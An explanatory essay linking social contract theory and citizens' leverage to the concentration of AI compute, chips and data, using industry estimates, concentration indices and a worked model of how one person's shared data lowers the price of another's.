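# Social contracts and the balance of power when a few groups control computing and data

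## What a social contract is and what gives citizens leverage

A social contract is the set of terms on which people accept political authority, meaning what they give a government and what they get back. Rulers and employers may have treated people well partly because they needed their work, money and obedience. The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems require large amounts of computing power and data, and a few companies and governments control most of both. Some researchers worry that AI will let these few do without much of what people now supply, in which case the terms could get worse.

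The phrase "social contract" has two meanings that are easy to run together, and the worry concerns them in different ways.

### A moral test and an actual bargain

Philosophers mostly use the social contract as a moral test of authority. By this test, rules are legitimate if the people who live under them would have reason to agree to them, even if nobody ever actually signed a contract. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* traces the idea back at least to Protagoras and Epicurus in ancient Greece, and its modern form to Thomas Hobbes, whom John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau followed.

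Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Without a common power to keep them in awe, people therefore live in a war of everyone against everyone, in which nobody can safely farm, build or trade. To end this war, each person agrees with every other to hand over the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same.

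In Locke's *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), people are free and equal before any government exists, but they lack a settled law, an impartial judge and the force to carry out a judgment. They set up a government to supply these things, and it may not tax them without their consent or that of their deputies. They hand over power in trust. In the chapter on the dissolution of government, Locke argued that rulers who try to seize their people's property or enslave them forfeit this power, which returns to the people.

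Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that force can never create a right. A robber with a pistol can make a traveller give up his purse, but the traveller has no duty to give it up if he could keep it. For Rousseau, authority is legitimate only when all citizens put themselves and their powers under the direction of the general will, the will of the citizens as one body, so that each still obeys only himself.

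The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces modern versions of the social contract to one scheme. Imagined choosers pick rules in a specified setting, and this gives real people a reason to comply with the rules, insofar as they can share the choosers' reasons. In the best-known version, by the American philosopher John Rawls, the choosers are behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their own particular circumstances, so they cannot tilt the rules in their own favour. The result therefore doesn't depend on how strong anybody actually is, and a citizen with no bargaining power has the same claim as a billionaire. Other versions are less favourable to weaker parties, and whether a contract can bind very unequal parties at all is disputed.

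The second meaning is a political claim that rulers concede rights, services and a say in government because they need something that people can refuse to provide. Rousseau touched on this too when he remarked that a king does not feed his subjects but gets his own living from them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, a critic of contract theory, explained the mechanism most clearly. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), he found it surprising how easily the few govern the many. He reasoned that because the many are always stronger, rulers depend entirely on opinion, meaning people's belief that the government is useful to them or has a right to rule. He thought this was true of tyrants as well. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, to follow him.

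A society can have a social contract in one of these senses without the other. A kind ruler who needed nobody might govern by rules that anyone would accept, and a harsh ruler might strike a stable bargain with his guards at everybody else's expense. AI mainly affects the bargain. It doesn't weaken the moral case for treating people as equals, but it may remove one of the reasons powerful people have acted on that case.

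A common and sound objection to the bargain story is that it tidies up a violent history. Hume pointed out in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. Even in the English revolution of 1688, which admirers of the contract liked to cite, a majority of seven hundred men decided for nearly ten million people. Hume also rejected the idea that people consent by staying in a country. A poor labourer who knows no foreign language and lives day to day on small wages cannot really leave, and Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who must now obey the captain or jump into the sea. More recent critics go further. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Contract Theory* reports that feminist and race-conscious philosophers have argued that talk of a contract may hide the subjugation of whole classes of people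 on which the contract depends.

American slavery shows how much this matters. The plantation economy depended on enslaved people's work, and their owners conceded almost nothing in return, because they could punish refusal with extreme violence and the law stood behind them. So being needed is not enough. People also have to be able to refuse, and to survive refusing. The bargain story still makes sense after this correction, as long as one reads it as a claim about when the strong give way, and drops any suggestion that the results were fair or that everyone had a seat at the table. (How workers and citizens won the concessions they did win is a long and mostly unpleasant story.)

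### Power, and what citizens can withhold

The usual definition of power comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922), he defined it as the chance that someone in a social relationship can get their way even when others resist, whatever gives them that chance. Because this definition covers any source of power, it lets us compare an army, a fortune and a warehouse full of computer chips. Power concentrates when fewer people can get their way when the rest resist.

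Leverage is a group's ability to make others take its interests into account by withholding something or threatening to act. It is the part of power that ordinary people have most of. The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on it. The theory starts from the premise that a ruler's own body and mind hold no more power than anyone else's, so the power to rule must come from outside him (International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016). In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp argues that this power comes from the cooperation of the population and of society's institutions, including the staff who carry out a ruler's orders.

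Citizens can withhold at least six things:

- Work. When bus drivers strike, a city's offices stand half empty, and the bus company starts to negotiate.
- Taxes. A plumber who takes cash and doesn't declare it costs the treasury little, but if most plumbers do it the government must either pay for many more inspectors or persuade people that the tax is worth paying.
- Military service. A young man who ignores his call-up letter leaves one bunk empty in a barracks, and ten thousand who ignore it may leave a general without a campaign.
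- Obedience as officials. A clerk at the housing office can decline to process an eviction that she believes to be illegal.
- Votes. A town that is about to lose its hospital can vote out the member of parliament who backed the closure.
- Acquiescence, meaning simply going along with things. Parking rules work because most drivers follow them when no warden is in sight.

Employers feel the first of these most directly, though customers can also take their money elsewhere. Governments feel all six.

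These forms of leverage are connected, and votes in particular depend on the others. An election changes who governs only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers and police accept the result. Locke wrote that a prince can destroy a lawful government by, among other things, preventing the legislature from meeting or changing how it is elected without the people's consent. He noted that the prince is well placed to try because he controls the state's force, treasure and offices. A government that no longer depended on the willing obedience of its officials could leave the right to vote in law and ignore the results.

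Leverage is also spread unevenly. Hume's sultan needed his mamluks far more urgently than he needed any one farmer. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, makes a similar point about modern leaders. Heads of state have had to rely on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them, and company leaders have had to rely on boards and senior executives. Ordinary citizens often benefit indirectly from this reliance, when a colonel or a judge refuses to go along with an order against them.

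Citizens have leverage only when they act together. One driver who stays at home in protest loses a day's pay, or perhaps the job. Hume noticed that even the men who carry out a usurper's orders may wish him gone, but none of them knows what the others think, and the usurper makes sure they don't find out. The review essay *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* explains Sharp's view that groups and institutions outside the ruler's control can act as a counterweight, especially when there are many of them spread widely through society. People learn through unions, churches and town councils that their neighbours are also fed up.

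### Compute, data and frontier models

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, the computer sets these numbers by making predictions about a huge number of examples, measuring how wrong they are, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the predictions are good. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

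Compute is the computing power that AI requires, mostly in the form of specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it to train a model, and they or their customers need it again every time the model runs. Running models matters as much to the balance of power as training them. A developer can copy a finished model at almost no cost, so the number of copies that can work at the same time depends mainly on how many chips are available, which makes a stock of chips a bit like a stock of workers.

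Data is the recorded material these systems use, such as text, pictures, computer code, medical files, and logs of what people click and buy. Developers train models on it, which makes the models more capable. Companies and governments also use it to learn about particular people, including where they go and whom they talk to. This gives a model's owner knowledge of the people the model might be used on.

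Frontier models are the most capable models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run and modify these "open-weight" models. This reduces the developer's control but doesn't change who owns the chips.

Control of computing and data might substitute for human cooperation. A ministry that employs a thousand clerks depends on them to keep coming to work, and any of them can resign, strike, leak a document or refuse an order. If an AI model could do the same work equally well, the ministry would need chips, electricity and a much smaller staff. The model's copies would not strike over pay, and the clerks they replaced could no longer stop the work by walking out. This assumes that the model reliably does what its operator wants, which developers cannot yet guarantee.

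Stead and Hobbs call this "human redundancy". They write that people have had a stake in the institutions they live under because they do valuable work, influence markets as buyers and sellers, serve in armies, and provide the cooperation that governments need to run. They argue that AI could undermine all four sources of leverage if firms, armies and law enforcement automate. Their post gives current figures for how concentrated chips and data centres are, but none for how far AI has already replaced workers, soldiers or officials. A technology that replaced only factory workers would leave soldiers and officials with as much leverage as before, but the worry is that AI might replace some of all three.

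Control of computing and data can also give its holders leverage without replacing anybody. If governments, hospitals and firms come to rely on one company's models or data centres, that company can threaten to cut them off or raise the price. This gives it leverage similar to that of strikers, but far fewer people need to agree to use it. Data about individuals also bears on the problem Hume described, because an owner who can see who is talking to whom may spot a strike or a plot while its members are still finding one another.

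### Four claims in a chain

The case for alarm can be put as four claims, each of which leans on the one before:

1. Control of compute, data and frontier models concentrates in a few hands.
2. Those who hold it come to need other people less.
3. Citizens therefore lose leverage over employers and rulers.
4. The terms of the social contract get worse for them.

Any of the four claims could be false even if the earlier ones are true, so finding one convincing is not enough reason to accept the conclusion. For illustration, a reader who gave each claim a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, should give all four together about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

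The first claim can be partly checked by measuring who controls computing power. Stead and Hobbs cite figures that put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. That share may not last, because rivals could build their own data centres and more efficient methods could need fewer chips.

A few groups could control computing and data and still depend on other people. One firm could own every data centre in a country and still need electricians to keep them running and customers with wages to spend. Whether such groups would keep needing people depends on what AI models can do, and on whether the models replace workers or mostly make them more productive, in which case an employer might want more workers.

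As for the third link, citizens might lose leverage at work but keep it at the ballot box, at least while officials and courts still honour election results. They might also use AI themselves, to organise or to check what a government is doing. But the third link can hold even if the first does not. If a hundred competing companies all sold cheap systems that did a bookkeeper's job, bookkeepers would lose their bargaining power even though control was not concentrated, and breaking up the largest owners would not restore it.

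People disagree most about the fourth claim, and evidence on it is the hardest to find. Optimists can point out that societies already look after many people who have little to withhold. Small children don't work, vote or serve in armies, yet governments spend heavily on their schooling. A sceptic will answer that children have parents who vote, and that states expect to need the children later. Optimists can add that if AI makes a society vastly richer, keeping everyone comfortable would cost AI's owners a tiny share of their wealth, and a few generous owners would be enough to pay for it.

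Locke held that a person has no real property in anything that someone else may rightfully take away whenever he likes. By that standard, a population could be well fed and well housed and still have a worse social contract than before, if it kept its food and housing only as long as the owners of the machines chose to provide them.

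## How control of computing power becomes concentrated

The first of the four claims was that a few groups end up controlling compute, data and frontier models. For compute, the causes are mostly ordinary economic ones, and the biggest is that developers must spend a great deal of money on a frontier model before it has any users.

### Why the biggest buyers get bigger

An AI developer has to pay for research and training up front, and the cost is the same whether the model attracts ten thousand users or a hundred million. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public information on about 500 large AI computing systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that the hardware cost of the leading systems roughly doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025 was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips, used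 about $7 billion of hardware and needed as much power as 250,000 households. If the trend continued, the leading system in 2030 would cost about $200 billion. A company can spread this cost over several models by reusing the chips, but a developer without access to a system on this scale will struggle to compete in building the most advanced models.

Costs like these lead to economies of scale, meaning that the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve its roughly one billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025.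 So perhaps $8 billion, or about $8 per user, went to research and training, whose cost depends little on the number of users. A rival with ten million users would need $800 from each of them to match that spending, unless investors covered part of it.

Large companies also benefit from economies of scope, which arise when one company can make several products together more cheaply than separate companies could make them apart. Google uses its chips to train its Gemini models, choose which adverts to show, and serve outside customers who rent computing power through its cloud business. With so many uses, it can afford to design chips of its own, and Epoch AI attributes Google's lead in computing power to them. Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra made the general argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025). As Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarises it, economies of scale and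 scope in compute, data and talent give the market for large general-purpose models a structural tendency towards concentration. (Data has its own ways of piling up.)

A successful AI company can then spend its revenue on more compute. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went from an annualised revenue of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that its compute spending would rise from about $3 billion in that quarter to about $6 billion in the next. With more compute it can serve more customers and train better models, and both should bring in more revenue. Anthropic also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the original Colossus data center and part of its successor from xAI, a competitor that had built the largest AI system in the world.

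This loop needs outside money to continue. The largest data-centre owners are increasing their infrastructure spending by about 70% a year while their operating cash flow grows by about 23%, according to an Epoch AI analysis covered in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has already raised $85 billion by selling shares. If investors become less willing to provide money, the build-out could slow, but ownership wouldn't necessarily become less concentrated, since a small newcomer would probably find it even harder to raise money.

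The last cause is the small number of suppliers further up the supply chain. Making advanced AI chips requires machines that print extremely fine circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working chip. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. When these suppliers can't expand quickly, they are likely to serve buyers who can commit billions of dollars in advance first.

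A single supplier, or the government it answers to, can also refuse to sell. Akimitsu gives the example of gallium. The metal makes up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely affect it, but losing the supply could stop production. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

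Controlling one of these bottlenecks gives a different kind of power from owning a data centre. ASML could keep a country from getting new chip-making machines, but it can't use its monopoly to run ten million copies of an AI model, because that requires having the chips.

### Who owns the chips

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres. Epoch AI counts five (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) and estimates that together they held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together held just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

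Nobody publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses chip makers' revenue and typical prices to estimate how many have been sold, then divides that total among buyers, as its *Methodology* explains. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, has told investors several times that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half between companies using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending figures. It then credits Google and Amazon with the custom chips they designed. This helps explain how five companies can hold 71% of all compute while buying little more than half of Nvidia's chips.

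Chips also differ in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak speed. One of Google's newer chips can do about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as 2.3 million. The world total at the end of 2025 was around 20 million H100-equivalents.

The results are approximate because peak speed isn't the same as useful work, and chips can start running weeks or months after they are sold. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024. Both estimates show the share rising, but they differ by several points, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because that quarter's data weren't final.

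Epoch AI's numbers also don't fit the figure that Stead and Hobbs cite, which gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google over two-thirds between them. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Subtracting that from the five companies' combined 71% leaves about 61% for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which is less than two-thirds even with Oracle included.

Pilz and colleagues asked where the machines stand, and got a rather different picture. The United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China about 15%, three times the share that Epoch AI gives to Chinese companies. There are several reasons for the gap:

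- A data centre that Microsoft owns in Sweden, say, counts towards Microsoft in Epoch AI's estimate and towards Sweden in the count by Pilz and colleagues.
- Pilz and colleagues could include only systems with public information about them, and estimate that they captured 10–20% of the total. Google says little about its own chips, so much of the largest owner's hardware is missing, which inflates everyone else's share.
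- Their data stop in early 2025. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, while official Nvidia exports to China paused after the United States tightened its controls.

The estimate based on chip sales is probably the better guide to China's overall share, because it starts from nearly all the leading chips sold. It may be a little low, since it leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but 100,000 H100s would be only half a percent of the world total at the end of 2025.

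Pilz and colleagues also found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell below 20%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. At those rates, the ratio between them grows about eightfold in six years, so a government that wanted to catch up by building its own systems would start far behind.

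### Owning chips and using them

Many of the companies that train frontier models own hardly any chips. OpenAI rents most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. The owner decides whom to rent to and on what terms, while the AI company decides what the chips work on. Either could claim to control the chips, which makes control hard to measure.

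Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 AI chips at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 0.6 million. These are middle estimates with wide ranges. DeepMind's true figure, for example, could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five best-resourced frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and newer figures mostly agree. Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take about three months to go from sale to operation, 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and the five used about 38% of them. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were running, and they used almost exactly half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight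 models and other systems, such as those that recommend content on Instagram.

This spare room could disappear quickly. Epoch AI works through a simple example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total only triples. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4/3, so after *t* years it is 20% × (4/3)^*t*:

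| Years from the start | Combined share of world compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 2.5 | 41% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 84% |

Two companies that grow only a third faster than the total double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80% within five. The formula gives an impossible 112% in the sixth year, so at some point their growth must slow to that of the total.

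Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, but two years is a short record to extrapolate from. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is also approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy. Once the leading companies had used up the spare capacity, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if that spending more than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

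### Measuring concentration along the supply chain

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share of a market. If three companies have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal companies score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, about 2.6 in the three-company example. American competition agencies treat a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

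The index can be low even when a few companies own most of a market. If Google has 25% of AI compute and the other four hyperscalers split their 46% equally, the five contribute 625 + (4 × 11.5²), or about 1,150, and the many smaller owners add little. An uneven split would raise the index somewhat, but on Epoch AI's figures it probably stays below the 1,800 threshold.

Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each stage of the AI supply chain, as of July 2026:

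| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three companies) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography (printing circuits) | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the chain. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its figures vary in quality. The high scores for chip production are fairly reliable because so few companies are involved. The score for models is much less reliable. It comes from one day's usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter that month, but China's six leading AI firms earn only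 about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Either OpenRouter's users are unusual or they pay very little for what they use. A score for models based on revenue would probably be well above 1,150.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) measured concentration differently in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used a language model to extract business relationships, such as investments and supply deals, from more than 13,000 public documents, then treated each company's share of those relationships as if it were a market share. On the scale used above, their index is about 200 for the network as a whole, 360 for AI models and 540 for computing and hardware.

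These low numbers are compatible with the preprint's because a small partnership counts as much as a contract worth billions. Cen and colleagues expect concentration to be higher if companies are weighted by revenue. Both studies find more concentration in hardware than in models. The most connected tenth of companies held about 80% of all relationships, but the searches started from 36 model developers, so the best-known companies may look more central than they are.

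Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising over time, but their evidence is mixed. The share held by the top tenth has trended upwards since late 2023. The number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration index has also trended upwards, which suggests that concentration is falling. Both can rise at once if many small companies join the network.

### What works against concentration

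Open-weight models are the clearest check on concentration at the model level. If a hospital can download a model and run it on any rented chips, the developer of a closed model can't as easily impose harsh terms on it. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, slightly more than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

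How much four months matters depends on the use. An employer who wants to automate bookkeeping can wait, and so can most hospitals. For a government defending its networks against a newly released model, four months could be a very long time. Anyone who wants to run an open-weight model for millions of people still needs many chips, and may well rent them from a hyperscaler.

Falling computing prices only partly offset the concentration of computing power. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a small company can now afford computing that only the leaders could afford a few years ago. But the cost of the leading systems has doubled annually over the same period, so competing with them keeps getting more expensive. Even the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most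 likely cause.

The leaders do compete with one another. Epoch AI can't say with confidence whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute at the end of 2025, Meta is spending heavily to catch up, and Anthropic's revenue rose sharply within a few months. There is also some sign of new buyers, as Nvidia told investors that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers outside the top five.

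Five rivals that hold 71% between them have less power over their customers than a single group with the same share would. Suppose a hospital trust runs its booking system on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft doubles the price. Moving to Amazon or Google would be slow and annoying, but the trust can threaten to do it, and Microsoft knows that. The big providers could remove that option only by acting together, and each would be tempted to break the agreement to win the trust's business. If one group owned them all, the trust would have no other big provider to switch to.

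Rivals can merge, as many American railway companies did, and the AI companies already have stakes in one another's success. Google rents chips to Anthropic while its subsidiary DeepMind competes with Anthropic, and Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. Google would risk its own rental income by putting pressure on Anthropic, which may protect Anthropic but also gives the two companies a common interest.

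The five hyperscalers are also all American, so a single government could put pressure on all of them at once. Akimitsu puts the index at around 500 when the organisations that produce frontier models are counted individually, but above 5,000 when they are grouped by country, because nearly all of them are in the United States or China.

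## How control of data becomes concentrated

Any number of companies can use the same data without using it up, so control of data becomes concentrated mainly because those who hold it keep others out. If five carmakers had each recorded ten million miles of driving, they could copy one another's recordings, and each would have fifty million miles to learn from. Economists call goods like this non-rival, and *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) builds its analysis on this property. A chip, by contrast, can do only so much work at a time, so when Google fills one with its own jobs, nobody else can use it.

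### Keeping others out

Companies can keep data to themselves more easily than they can keep ideas. Engineers change jobs and take what they know with them, but a company can encrypt a large dataset and track who opens it. Jones and Tonetti give the example of self-driving cars, where machine learning methods are public but each firm gathers its own driving data and keeps it private.

Firms also have reasons to hoard data. A carmaker may refuse to sell its driving data, even when sharing would make everybody's cars safer, because the data could help a rival displace the company. Software that spots skin cancer would learn more from the images of every patient in a country than from those of one hospital network, but the network may gain too little from selling its images to do so.

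Control of data, unlike ownership of chips, can be lost without anything going missing. Someone can copy a dataset and leave the original in place. The owner may not notice for months and can't get the copy back.

### Whether users' data protects the leaders

The usual argument is that data entrenches large companies by creating a loop. More users generate more data, the data improves the product, and the better product attracts more users (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, *Personal Data as a Human Right*, 2026). *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) adds that a company can build its models into its own office software or search engine and use the usage data gathered there to improve its next products. Neither paper measures how strong the loop is.

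The strength of the feedback loop between data and sales greatly affects how far large companies pull ahead. In a simple model by Jones and Tonetti, a company's output is *Y* = *D*^*η* × *L*, where *D* is its data, *L* is its workforce and *η* (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much data matters. Each sale produces more data, so *D* grows in proportion to *Y*. Solving for output makes *Y* proportional to *L*^(1/(1−*η*)). If *η* is 0.1, a company that doubles its workforce increases its output about 2.2-fold, slightly more than the twofold increase it would get without the loop. If *η* is 0.5, output quadruples, and small companies would find it very hard to keep up.

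The evidence that Jones and Tonetti review suggests diminishing returns to data. Chiou and Tucker (2017) found little evidence that the length of time search engines kept records of past searches had a large effect on the accuracy of later ones. Bajari and colleagues (2018) found that Amazon's sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data on it, so four times as much history gave only twice the improvement. Having more products in the same category hardly helped. Azevedo and colleagues (2019), however, suggested that a few rare changes to a search engine may have very high returns, which would favour a company with enough users to test many changes.

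All of these studies are older than today's chatbots, which may learn more from their users than a sales forecast does. For example, a programmer who corrects a model's code shows its developer where the model went wrong. But the argument that users' data protects incumbents is still mostly theoretical. OpenAI had no search engine or social network when it released ChatGPT in 2022, yet ChatGPT reached about a billion users.

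### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) explains why people get so little for their data even when companies need it. When one person shares her data, she also reveals something about people who resemble her, a side effect known as a data externality. Those people then have less to protect, so they will accept less for their own data.

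Suppose a platform wants to predict how much Ann and Ben would each pay for a flight. Its uncertainty about each of them, measured as the average squared error of its best guess, starts at 1. Each person's data, on its own, would cut the platform's uncertainty about that person to 0.5. Ann values her privacy at 1 per unit of uncertainty, so if Ben sells nothing, she wants at least 0.50 for her data.

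Now suppose Ann and Ben are very alike, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and Ben sells. The platform's uncertainty about Ann falls by 0.9² ÷ 2, or about 0.41, to about 0.59, although she has sold nothing. In the model, if an uncertainty of *m* remains about Ann after others have sold, her own data removes a further *m*²/(1 + *m*), or 0.22 here. She should therefore accept 0.22, less than half her original price.

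Ben is in the same position once Ann sells. The platform can buy both people's data for 0.44, which is less than the 0.50 it would have paid for one person's data alone. Buying both costs less than buying one whenever the correlation is above about 0.85.

With more sellers, the price keeps falling. The same formula gives these results when every pair of people has a correlation of 0.9:

| Other people who sell | Uncertainty about Ann already removed | Price of Ann's data |
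|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

In the last row, if Ann refused, the platform would lose only about 1% of what it could learn about her. People are rarely this alike, and the effect is weaker when they differ more. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred other sellers would lower her price from 0.50 to 0.17.

Consent doesn't protect Ann and Ben from a loss. When both sell, each receives 0.22 for a loss of privacy worth 0.63. Ann agrees to her own sale, but most of her loss comes from Ben's, which she has no say in. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform can profitably buy from both even if they value their privacy at up to 2.8 times what the information is worth to the platform. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse.

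The model assumes that people dislike being predicted. If Ann and Ben valued their privacy less than the platform valued the information, the sale would benefit the three of them overall, and the externality would only shift the gains towards the platform. But that shift is what matters for bargaining power. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, note that companies acquire valuable data through billions of exchanges that each seem trivial to the user. A person who clicks "reject" may be making a reasonable choice about her own privacy, but she has almost no leverage over the company.

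If Ann and Ben could each count on the other to refuse, neither would sell for less than 0.50. This is the basic case for bargaining over data collectively. Without such an agreement, someone who shares nothing is still exposed by the data her friends share, which matters for protesters as well as shoppers.

### How the open web has been closing

AI developers took much of their training data from the public web using crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy web pages. A website can state which crawlers it accepts in a file called robots.txt. The file is a request with no legal force of its own, although the major search engines respect it.

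Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, tracked requests to keep crawlers out at 14,000 web domains that had supplied three widely used sets of training text. They counted a domain as restricted if it completely shut out the crawler of at least one major AI developer or web archive. Restricted domains supplied about 1% of all the text in mid-2023 and 5–7% by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained domains, the restricted share of text rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year, and for news sites it reached nearly 45%.

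More recent figures count websites instead of text, so they aren't directly comparable with that series. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.1% blocked Anthropic's. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), just under 60% of the top 500 news sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with fewer than 10% of the top retailers. News sites may lose readers when chatbots summarise their articles, while retailers usually want chatbots to have information about their products.

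Website owners used to accept crawlers because search engines sent visitors to their sites. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites figures from mid-2025 showing that AI companies sent far fewer visitors per page collected than Google did. Google's search crawler collected about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's collected 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. The figures come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web and sells tools for controlling crawlers.

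In September 2026, Cloudflare reported that 17% of site owners restricted AI training, while fewer than 1% blocked search crawlers. This gap can help a company that uses one crawler for both purposes. Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules* that a small site that depends on search visitors may have to let such a crawler in and accept that it also collects training data. A new AI company has no search traffic to offer in return for access. In this case, a strong position in search brings in data for AI, whether or not users' data improves the product.

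Google is the main example, sending sites about 88% of their referral visits. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear claim in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that its combined crawler lets it access about twice as much information as leading AI companies can. They work for Cloudflare, which gains customers when site owners worry about crawlers, so the claim needs independent checking. Google also offers a robots.txt setting that keeps a site's pages out of training for its Gemini models without affecting their search ranking. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, Cloudflare began using this setting in September 2026 for sites that had chosen to block training. If many sites make that choice, Google's advantage in training data should shrink.

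A publisher that uses robots.txt to block AI crawlers may lose readers while crawlers that ignore the file still copy its pages. PPC Land reports that some AI systems in Europe fetched pages that site owners had asked them not to visit. It also cites research from Rutgers and Wharton which found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

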